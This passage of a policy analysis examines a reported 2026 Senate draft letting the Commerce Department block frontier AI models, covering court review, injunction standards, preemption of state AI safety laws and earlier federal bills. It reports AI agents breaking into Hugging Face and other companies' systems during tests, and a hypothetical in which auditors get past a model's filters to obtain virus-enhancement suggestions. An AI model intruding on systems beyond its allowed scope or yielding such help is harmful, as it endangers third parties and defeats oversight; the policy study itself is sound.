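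If the draft gave the blocking power to the president rather than to a department, developers would lose review under the APA unless Congress wrote a substitute into the bill. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under that law.

### What the government would have to prove first

Under a court-first design, the government would be the one asking for help, and it would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the judge decides the case. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) sets the usual test. Justia's *Starbucks Need Not Rehire Pro-Union Employees, Supreme Court Rules* quotes its four parts. The party that wants the injunction must show that:

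- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of equities, which mostly means the hardship to each side, favors it;
- the injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off California because it could injure whales. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required a likelihood. It ruled for the Navy because the public interest in realistic training outweighed any harm the groups had shown.

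Federal agencies have to meet the same test unless Congress provides otherwise. In 2022, workers at a Starbucks in Tennessee announced plans to unionize and invited a television crew into the store after hours. Starbucks fired several of them, and the National Labor Relations Board asked a court to order them reinstated while the board considered the case. Some courts had been granting the board injunctions under an easier two-factor test, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds That Traditional, Four-Part Preliminary Injunction Standard Applies* (2024). In *Starbucks v. McKinney*, the Supreme Court told them to use the *Winter* test, noting that a preliminary injunction is "never awarded as of right" (quoted in JD Supra).

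The labor statute lets courts grant whatever temporary relief they think "just and proper", as Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Hands NLRB a Piping Hot Wake-Up Call* explains. That phrase was too vague to change the four-part *Winter* test. If the Senate draft simply authorized Commerce to "seek an injunction", a court would almost certainly apply all four parts.

The second part is hard to meet when a risk is catastrophic but unlikely. Suppose the best evidence suggests a 2% chance that releasing a model will lead to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths, which most people would think more than enough reason to wait. But a 2% chance does not make the attack likely, and the Supreme Court held in *Winter* that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. The government could argue that the release itself is the irreparable harm, because nobody can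 take back what users have learned from the model. Some judges would probably accept this argument, but a law about catastrophes should not depend on their doing so.

Congress can fix the problem by clearly writing a different test into the law. Section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets a court stop conduct after weighing the equities and the commission's likelihood of success, and courts have generally not required the commission to prove irreparable harm. Congress can even take away most of a judge's discretion. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Endangered Species Act required it to halt a nearly finished dam to save a small fish, whatever the cost. For frontier models, Congress could tell courts to grant an injunction when the government shows a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even if that harm is unlikely.

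### The example of mergers

Regulators already have to go to court to block a large merger. Companies planning one must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents. If they still object when the wait ends, they have to ask a federal judge to stop the deal.

A judge's preliminary ruling often settles the case. In October 2024 a judge granted the commission an injunction against the merger of the handbag makers Tapestry and Capri, and the companies abandoned the deal about three weeks later. In 2023 another judge refused to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard, and Microsoft completed the purchase three months later. A frontier model becomes outdated faster than a merger agreement does, so a preliminary ruling on a model would probably be just as decisive.

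Merger review works largely because companies must give notice and wait. Without those requirements, the agencies would hear about many mergers too late to sue. None of the reports on the Senate draft mentions anything similar for models, and Trump's June order only invites developers to show their models early. If the government had to go to court before blocking a model, but developers had no duty to give notice, it would have to rely on the developer announcing its plans or an auditor happening to be there at the right time.

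Mergers are also easier to undo. Although the process is slow and messy, a court can order a company to sell a business it should not have bought. It can do little about a pathogen design that a user has already saved.

### An invented model under both designs

In this hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. On 11 May, government auditors report that the model, with its safeguards off, suggested changes to a virus that government scientists think could make the virus more dangerous. With the safeguards on, the model usually refused, but the auditors got around its filters in 4 of 50 attempts. The developer replies that it has repaired the filters and that the suggestions resemble published research. The scientists disagree, but their reasons are classified.

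Under an order-first design, the secretary issues an order on 20 May, and the developer sues. The developer must show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful. Its best argument is that the secretary ignored the repair. The judge mainly considers the evidence the secretary had on 20 May, so a better test of the new filters on 25 May may have little effect on the ruling.

The model stays off the market unless the judge suspends the order, which requires the developer to meet a test much like *Winter*'s. The developer can argue that its losses are irreparable because it can't normally recover lost sales from the government. But it also has to convince the judge that releasing a possibly dangerous model serves the public interest, so it will probably have to wait for a final ruling, perhaps for months. Even if it wins, the judge may just send the decision back to the secretary, who can issue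 a new order with better reasons.

Judges reviewing national security decisions sometimes read classified evidence without showing it to the company involved, but the company still sees some of the evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond to it. The developer in the example could expect a summary of the auditors' findings but not the scientists' full reasoning.

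Under a court-first design, Justice Department lawyers file a lawsuit on 20 May on the secretary's behalf. The developer only has to defend itself, and it can release the model if the judge has not acted by 1 June. The government therefore asks for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can issue within a day. The order usually lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can renew it once. If the judge grants it on 29 May and renews it, the parties have until about 26 June to argue over a preliminary injunction.

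This time the government has the burden of proof. Its auditors may have to testify, and the developer's lawyers can question them about the 4 successes and call their own experts. The judge can also consider what has happened since 20 May, including the repair.

Secret evidence is a much bigger problem for the government here. Judges are reluctant to grant an injunction based on evidence the other side can't answer, and the federal law on handling classified information at trial covers only criminal cases. The government could give the developer an unclassified summary, let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence, or leave the evidence out and risk losing. Congress could avoid much of this problem by writing a procedure for secret evidence into the bill. Both sides would also want the judge to seal some unclassified parts of the file, since a public list of the suggested changes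 would itself be a hazard.

The burden of proof could easily decide the case. Suppose auditors attack the repaired filters another 50 times and fail every time. By the usual 95% standard, that result is still compatible with a success rate of almost 6% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker who tried 50 times would very probably get through at least once. This remaining doubt hurts whichever side bears the burden, whether the developer has to prove that the order was unreasonable or the government has to prove that harm is likely.

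A compromise would let the secretary block the model immediately, but the order would lapse after a fixed period unless a judge upheld it. In the example, the order of 20 May might expire on 19 June. This would protect the public while the court considered the evidence, and the government would still have to prove its case. It seems the best of the three arrangements for preventing harm that cannot be undone, provided that Congress sets a short deadline and forbids officials from simply reissuing the order.

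### What Anthropic objected to

Anthropic's own policy proposals include that compromise as an option, which makes the company's reported objection to the Senate bill harder to interpret. Newsquawk reports that, according to Punchbowl's sources, Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems and opposed giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power". Neither Anthropic nor the three senators seem to have explained the dispute publicly. In Everett and Gold's report, Cruz attributes the standstill to a lack of bipartisan agreement, which could also be true if some senators shared the company's objections.

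Anthropic had supported blocking in principle. About two weeks before the June shutdown, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory third-party testing that would let governments block high-risk deployments, according to Lau and colleagues. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that there should ultimately be a way "to block or deter" models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and set out options for doing so.

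Under those options, a government agency would review a developer's published documents for specific violations, such as failing to publish a required report or hiring an evaluator who was unqualified or had too little access. The most serious violation would be a finding, by the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation, that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

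Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. Congress could require it to sue for every remedy, with faster lawsuits or provisional orders for imminent catastrophic risks. Congress could also allow it to respond only to the listed violations, not to its own assessment of risk.

"Ongoing" could therefore mean that Anthropic objected to a power with no expiry date, or to one that continued after a model's release. The explanation that best fits its framework is that it objected to letting Commerce seek an injunction whenever the department thought a model dangerous, without first identifying a violation. Anthropic's October proposal would have required the government to show a court an imminent danger, which also suggests that the company accepts blocking but wants narrow grounds for it.

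Narrow grounds for blocking a model have a drawback. In the invented case, government auditors found the danger. If the developer's own assessment and its independent evaluator both considered the model safe, an agency that could not rely on its own judgment would have to allow the release. The government could avoid this by acting as the independent evaluator itself, which Anthropic describes as the ideal in the long run. Until then, the restriction would stop the agency from blocking a model when only government auditors had found a danger, which is when the Senate draft's auditors seem most useful.

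Anthropic's framework would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and an outside evaluator publish a review of it. These documents should let readers reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all of the developer's information. Under the Senate draft, as reported, only the secretary would receive the proof of safety. Publication would let outsiders notice if the secretary blocked one model on weak evidence or ignored strong evidence against another.

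Newsquawk's commentary oversimplifies the dispute as one between an industry that prefers transparency and a regulator with a standing power to intervene. Anthropic's framework includes both disclosure and enforcement. But Newsquawk may be right that the negotiators could settle on a narrower bill that required only disclosure. Under such a bill, the developer in the example could release its model on 1 June along with a candid report about the virus.

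### Political misuse

Lawmakers who give the government power to block a product have to consider how an administration might use that power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic is the obvious example. When Trump barred it from government business, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said he would seek bipartisan support for legislation in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate’s Wyden Pledges Battle Over Pentagon Ban on Anthropic* (2026). A judge paused the Pentagon's supply-chain label in March, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, five months before the final ruling against the label. A blocking power would be more dangerous if the same administration held it, because it would cut a developer off from every customer rather than just the government and its contractors.

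After the June shutdown, House members from both parties wrote to the administration to ask why it had acted and whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same treatment, Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. Six days after the order, the government still had not officially explained it. After Commerce lifted the controls, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut safety and governance worldwide.

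APA review would help with some of this. The secretary would need to give reasons, and an agency that changes its position has to acknowledge the change and justify it. Courts can also reject an official explanation they don't believe. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a commerce secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed "contrived". Such rulings are rare, though, and a secretary with a real test result and a hidden motive would be much harder to catch.

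A court-first design protects developers better, because officials would have to convince a judge before blocking a model. But it would not help a developer that gave in to private pressure, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

Both designs also do little to prevent favoritism. An administration could block one company's model and leave a friendly company's equally dangerous model alone. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts generally won't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Anthropic proposes that the agency hold all models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards, and that developers be able to quickly challenge remedies imposed on them. But a developer that escaped a block would have no reason to sue. Congress would have to let someone else go to court, or at least require the secretary to publish decisions not to act.

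### Delay and deterrence

If the government goes to court to block a model, the judge may take too long to act. Restraining orders reduce this risk, at least when officials know about a release in advance, because a judge who receives alarming evidence from government scientists will probably stop the release for two weeks to review it. The greater risk is that the government has only a vague suspicion and needs those two weeks to find out whether it is right. An official can issue an order on that basis more easily than a judge can.

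Delay hurts developers more under an order-first design. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order ended before a judge ruled, and Ralls waited about 22 months for its appeal ruling. A frontier model kept off the market that long would have little commercial value left, so the right to challenge an order would be of little use unless the court had a deadline. Congress could send cases directly to an appeals court and require a decision within, say, 60 days.

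A power to block also may not deter much by itself. A careless developer that risks only a postponed release may accept that risk, especially when the government has few people to check. Fines need to be large to deter developers. For a developer earning $50 million a day, the maximum fine of $1 million in California's SB 53 is about half an hour's revenue. Anthropic suggests penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Its proposed ban on further deployments would probably worry developers more, because a single false report could also delay their next model.

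If a developer defied an injunction, a judge could hold it in contempt and impose daily fines until it complied. If it defied the secretary's order, the consequences would depend on penalties in the draft, and nobody has reported any.

### Models already released or used only inside the company

Every September account of the draft's blocking power described it as a power to block a model's release. Read strictly, that power would not have allowed the June shutdown, because Anthropic had already released Fable and Mythos. This would be a serious gap, since testers often find a jailbreak or a dangerous ability only after a model is in wide use. An "ongoing" injunction power might have been an attempt to close it.

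Blocking a model by mistake does more harm when people already use it. A hospital or a software company may rely on it, and a judge applying *Winter* would have to weigh that disruption. Anthropic would reserve such orders for extreme cases, and it refers to restricting use and access as well as withdrawal. A court could, for example, order a developer to switch off the model's biology functions for unvetted users and leave everything else running. Such limited orders would often be enough, and Commerce eventually accepted a similar restriction in June when it let vetted organizations use Mythos again.

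Models that never leave the company are harder to block because a ban on releases does not affect them. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July used two models, including an advanced internal prototype, and also broke into a system belonging to a client of Modal, another technology company, according to Lau and colleagues. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

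A judge can order a company to stop almost any conduct that a statute makes unlawful, so the court-first design could cover internal use if Congress defined the violation broadly enough. An order from the secretary could also cover it. In either case, the government would have difficulty finding out about dangerous internal use in time. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to include riskier internal models in their risk reports, but a report every six months is unlikely to reveal a dangerous test before it starts.

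Florida has already asked a court to go further than blocking a release. Lau and colleagues report that in September the state sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

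## The override of state AI laws

If Congress passed the draft, OpenAI could argue that Florida's lawsuit had to stop, because the draft would take away some of the states' power to regulate frontier models. Rozen reported that it would block states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks" posed by AI models. One aide gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example. That leaves open which other risks the clause would cover and whether states could still do anything about them.

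### Floors, ceilings and lists of risks

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can decide how much states may regulate in the same area. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. A federal ceiling stops states from going further. For medical devices, federal law forbids state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, but states can still enforce duties that match them.

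The clause Rozen describes seems to go further than a ceiling. If a state can't enforce its own laws on a risk, its attorney general couldn't sue a developer even for breaking a state rule identical to the federal one. But an aide summarizing an ordinary ceiling might use the same words.

Congress must also decide which risks the override covers. The aide's example is consistent with a narrow override, which might cover only biological and nuclear weapons, or a broad one, which might cover every catastrophic risk or all regulation of AI models.

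Small differences in wording could decide whether victims can still sue. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a widower sue an engine maker under ordinary negligence law, even though a federal boat safety statute overrode any state "law or regulation" that differed from federal rules. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices prevented a patient from suing over an approved catheter. If the draft refers to "laws", as Rozen's paraphrase does, victims of an AI disaster could probably still seek damages in state court. Florida's case is less certain, because the state wants to restrict what OpenAI develops in the future.

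### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as following the same core template. New York and Illinois copied the thresholds in California's SB 53, its main duties for large developers and almost all of its definition of catastrophic risk. The laws differ mainly in timing, audits and penalties.

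| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026; safety plans and audits begin in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
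| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version is closer to California's law than the first was, but keeps a much shorter reporting deadline.

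The audit is the main addition in Illinois. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see unredacted documents, can have no financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid based on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations, including following its own safety plan, so a developer that follows a poor plan could still pass.

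None of the three laws lets officials stop a model because it is dangerous. The closest provisions are in the New York and Illinois laws, which bar a large developer from operating a frontier model unless it files a statement of its owners and contacts and pays a share of the cost of administering the law. In Illinois the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for a large developer.

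The draft would therefore give the federal government a power that no state has under these laws. But the state laws require developers to publish information, while under the draft, as reported, they would send proof to the secretary only when asked. If Congress overrode the state requirements without replacing them, the public could know less about frontier models than it does now.

### Incident reports under each design

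Suppose that in March 2028 a large developer discovers two incidents. In the first, a terrorist used its model's expert help to make a biological weapon that seriously injured 60 people. In the second, the developer lost control of a model that then disabled hospital equipment and injured a patient. Both are critical safety incidents in all three states. The immediate danger has passed, so the developer doesn't have to meet the 24-hour deadline they set for incidents posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

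No published account of the draft gives a deadline for reporting incidents, so the table uses an invented federal rule that requires a report to Commerce within 10 days. The last row assumes no federal rule.

| Design | Biological attack | Hospital incident |
|---|---|---|
| State laws only | New York and Illinois in 72 hours, California in 15 days | The same |
| Federal floor | Commerce in 10 days, plus all three states | The same |
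| Narrow override (biological and nuclear weapons) | Commerce only | Commerce, plus all three states |
| Broad override (all catastrophic risks) | Commerce only | Commerce only |
| Narrow override without a federal reporting duty | Nobody | All three states |

With a federal floor, the developer would have to report the same facts to five offices. A broad override would reduce that to one, but the report could arrive a week later than New York's law allows. In the last row, which is closest to what Rozen's sources described, the developer would have to report the injured patient but not the biological attack. If the reporting duty that KFGO mentioned exists, it might fill this gap.

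The states have already offered another way to avoid duplicate reports. California lets its Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar provision, but developers must send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, but only if the federal law also required equivalent independent audits.

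The hypothetical 10-day rule would be fast enough for California but too slow for New York and Illinois. A 72-hour federal rule could satisfy California and New York, and adding annual outside audits could satisfy Illinois. Congress could therefore remove most of the duplication without overriding any state's law. Supporters of preemption would probably object that this lets the strictest state set the federal standard and leaves state officials to decide whether a federal law is good enough.

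### From the 99–1 vote to the December order

Even a narrow override would face suspicion, because in 2025 Cruz tried to stop states from regulating AI without putting federal rules in place of theirs. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in Trump's budget bill, and Cruz took it up in the Senate. Senate rules keep unrelated policy out of such bills, so he tied the moratorium to federal grants for broadband and AI. Axios reported that this backfired when opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program as well as of $500 million in new money.

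Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. She backed out less than a day later, Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. In a floor speech, she listed AI bills that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had acted instead. Cantwell, who called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies", joined her in moving to strike the moratorium.

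On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The Senate was less hostile to preemption than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed, and other supporters may have done the same. Cantwell said afterwards that the result gave senators time to write a national framework. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would replace the state laws it overrode with federal duties, so a senator who opposed the moratorium could consistently support the draft.

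House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, with Trump's support, by looking for a way to add an override to the annual defense policy bill. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. Government Technology noted that states that did not comply also risked losing broadband funding Congress had approved. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump also asked for a proposal that Congress could pass.

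States continued to enact AI laws after the order. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act about a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and Illinois followed in July 2026. By then House negotiators had proposed a much shorter override, judging by the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

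### The case for one set of rules

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework has to override state law because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about whether frontier developers face a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the Illinois law adds to one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three state laws "essentially a national framework". Both descriptions are partly right, since the laws share definitions but differ on deadlines and audits.

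The companies that have to comply with state AI laws seem able to tolerate them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill in May, Axios reported, although leading developers had also pushed for a single federal standard. OpenAI's Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that if enough big states passed similar laws, they would create a national standard without Congress.

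So the cost of complying is a weak reason to override these three laws, but a better reason to limit future ones. A fourth state could require something different, and if Florida got a court order stopping OpenAI from developing models, it would affect OpenAI's customers in all fifty states.

Supporters of an override can also argue that weapons risks are a federal job. State officials generally can't see classified information about weapon design, and states have no nuclear laboratories of their own. Nuclear power provides a precedent. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, though it let California refuse new plants on economic grounds.

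This would be a strong argument against a state that wanted to test models for nuclear knowledge or block them. It is much weaker against the existing laws, under which developers assess their own models and can redact anything that would endanger national security. California's officials don't need nuclear expertise to receive a report that somebody used a model to build a bomb.

The two arguments also support different clauses. Federal expertise in weapons justifies a narrow override, but that would do little to make state rules uniform. A developer would still need a safety plan for all three states covering chemical and radiological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, and could leave out only the parts on biological and nuclear weapons. Uniformity requires a broad override, which would also remove state rules on loss of control, where the federal government has no comparable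 expertise.

### What the states would give up

In a September letter, the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate for a strong federal floor that left states free to go further. It wrote that Congress should not eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed the letter. Pritzker had complained when he signed the Illinois law that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

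Whether the draft is weaker than the state laws depends on how often officials would use it. The state duties apply automatically, so a developer that releases a new model has to publish its report even if no California official follows up. No provision described in press accounts of the draft would oblige the secretary to use any of the new powers. If the secretary did nothing, a broad override would leave developers with a duty of care that nobody checked. Trump's opposition to new rules and CAISI's small size make this a realistic worry.

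An override could also remove protections that the federal government would want to keep. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to federal authorities, among others. If a court decided that these laws were "governing" the risks covered by the override, the employees most likely to tell the commerce secretary that a company's proof was misleading would lose some of their protection for doing so.

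The state laws have barely been tested. California's has been in force for less than a year, and its first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. The law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. New York's law has not taken effect, and Illinois will not require its first audit until 2028. Opponents of the override are right that it would replace existing duties with a power nobody has used, but they can't yet show that those duties have prevented much harm.

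Congress could reduce the risk of the trade by delaying the override. State laws could stay enforceable until Commerce publishes its criteria, hires enough testers and sets up its own incident reporting, and they could take effect again if the department stops doing this work. Developers would have to follow both sets of rules for a year or two, which seems a modest burden given how similar the state laws are. The delay would also give companies that want a single standard a reason to press for a properly funded CAISI.

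## Earlier federal proposals to review or stop frontier models, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, senators published three main plans for controlling which frontier models reach the public. Unlike the 2026 draft, none of them would have overridden state law. Their requirements for developers also became less strict over time. The 2023 framework would have required developers to hold a license, a 2024 bill would have let a Commerce official prohibit a release, and a 2025 bill would stop only developers that refuse to cooperate with government testing.

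### The 2023 licensing framework

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The next month the executive director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new body "to license AI software". In September Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee, and Hawley, its senior Republican, published a one-page outline of an AI law with licensing as its first item.

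Under the outline from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The proposal therefore covered harms to individuals as well as catastrophic risks. For example, a faulty facial recognition system can put an innocent person in jail.

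To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants.

The outline does not make clear whether a developer would need permission for each new model. The conditions concern the company's programs, so a licensed developer might have been free to release new models without further permission. The outline also has no rule for a model that does badly in the developer's own tests.

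The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), kept in the AGORA database of AI laws, offers no appeal to a developer that fails to get a license. It mentions courts mainly as a place where victims could sue AI companies, and it suggests letting state attorneys general share in enforcement.

Blumenthal called the outline "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress never enacted the outline. Two years later, he and Hawley introduced a bill on testing frontier models that did not include the outline's licensing requirement.

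### The 2024 Romney bill

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, also proposed licensing at first. In April 2024 he and three colleagues published a framework limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It would apply to "only the very largest and most advanced models", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. For those models it was stricter than Blumenthal and Hawley's outline. Under the text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, developers would have to notify an oversight body before they start training and "obtain a license from the oversight entity prior to release".

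The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Romney introduced in December with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, dropped the license. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, run by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The bill is probably the closest precedent for the draft, because it combined a duty to give Commerce evidence of safety with a power to stop a release.

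It covered models, including foreign ones, that people in the United States could use and that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold California adopted a year later. The models also had to be either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would count as a developer, even a small firm that had downloaded the model. California's SB 53 leaves that case unclear.

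The office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it and submit the results with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The under secretary could open a review, request more material, and prohibit deployment if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. Only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks counted, so the office could not have blocked a model because people might lose control of it. The bill left the testing to the developer, whereas the 2026 draft would let the secretary send auditors.

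The evaluation would measure how much a model added to a baseline of what a person could do "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices made a similar comparison by giving one group only the internet. In June 2026, Anthropic defended Fable partly by arguing that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Under this definition, GPT-5.5's abilities would not have raised the baseline, because it would presumably have been a covered model too. The rule stops developers from justifying one dangerous release by pointing to another. It also lets officials block a model when many others already have the same ability, which would protect hardly anyone.

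The bill was unclear about whether the developer had to wait for the review to finish before deploying a model. The developer had to run the evaluation and give notice, and it could not deploy a model that the under secretary had prohibited. But the bill did not expressly forbid deploying the day after giving notice, while the review was still going on. Commerce could issue regulations on timing and would presumably have imposed a waiting period, since a review would be of little use once anyone could download the model. The developer did not need approval if the under secretary did not open a review.

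Senator King's office, in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, compared the evaluations to those of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), whose review led to Obama's order against Ralls. In both processes, the review period starts only when officials accept a company's notice. The Romney bill gave the proposed office 90 days from that point, so officials who wanted more time could have delayed acceptance.

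A developer whose model the office blocked could submit new material for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Either could take 90 days, so a full review followed by an appeal could last about six months. The bill did not provide for an appeal to a judge, but the developer could probably still have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the bill did not exempt the office from that law.

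Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Failing to comply with the act would also have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. A large developer might have treated the fines as a business expense, but its executives would have risked prison personally.

If Congress had passed the bill at once, the office's rules would have been due in December 2025, six months before Commerce forced Fable off the market. The rules might not have helped with the jailbreak. A review could begin only after a developer gave notice that it wanted to deploy a model, and the under secretary had to announce any prohibition within five days of finishing the review. The bill gave the office no clear power to reopen a case when someone found a new flaw in a model already on sale.

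The bill did more than the draft, as reported, to find developers unknown to officials. It would require owners of data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second to report where the centers are. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes at least a million seconds, or about 12 days. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would also have to check who their foreign customers are.

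The bill authorized $50 million for the office, more than three times CAISI's annual funding, but Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate spending law. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and he retired. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

### The 2025 Risk Evaluation Act

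On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would require the Energy Department to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. The bill's duties would apply to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a model for use in commerce, starting when a developer takes steps to begin training.

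Developers would have to take part in the testing program and give the energy secretary any information it needs, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. This is far more than the test results Romney wanted. The department could then test the model on its own computers with the safeguards removed. But holding the weights of every leading American model would make the department a major target for spies, and the bill has no section on protecting the weights.

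Under the bill, a developer may deploy its model if it has participated in the program and supplied what the secretary requested. The department sends the developer a formal report on the risks, but an unfavorable report does not block the model's release. The bill contains no clearance step, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described its fine as a penalty for operating without "government clearance".

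Under the Romney bill, the under secretary could have prohibited the hypothetical model described earlier, whose filters failed in 4 of 50 attempts, and the developer could have submitted repaired filters for another review. Under the 2025 bill, the developer would receive a report describing the weakness and could release the model the next day. However, the 2025 bill would bar a developer from releasing even a harmless model if it refused to hand over its training data.

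The Energy Department might still be able to delay a release. The bill does not define participation or set a deadline for finishing the tests. If participating means completing them, a slow department could block a model indefinitely without finding it dangerous. The bill has no appeal procedure, so the developer would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay.

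Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in Romney's, and includes no prison term. The fine also applies to a developer that refuses to participate but releases nothing, so the program could cover models that a company still uses only internally, at least if it built them for commercial use.

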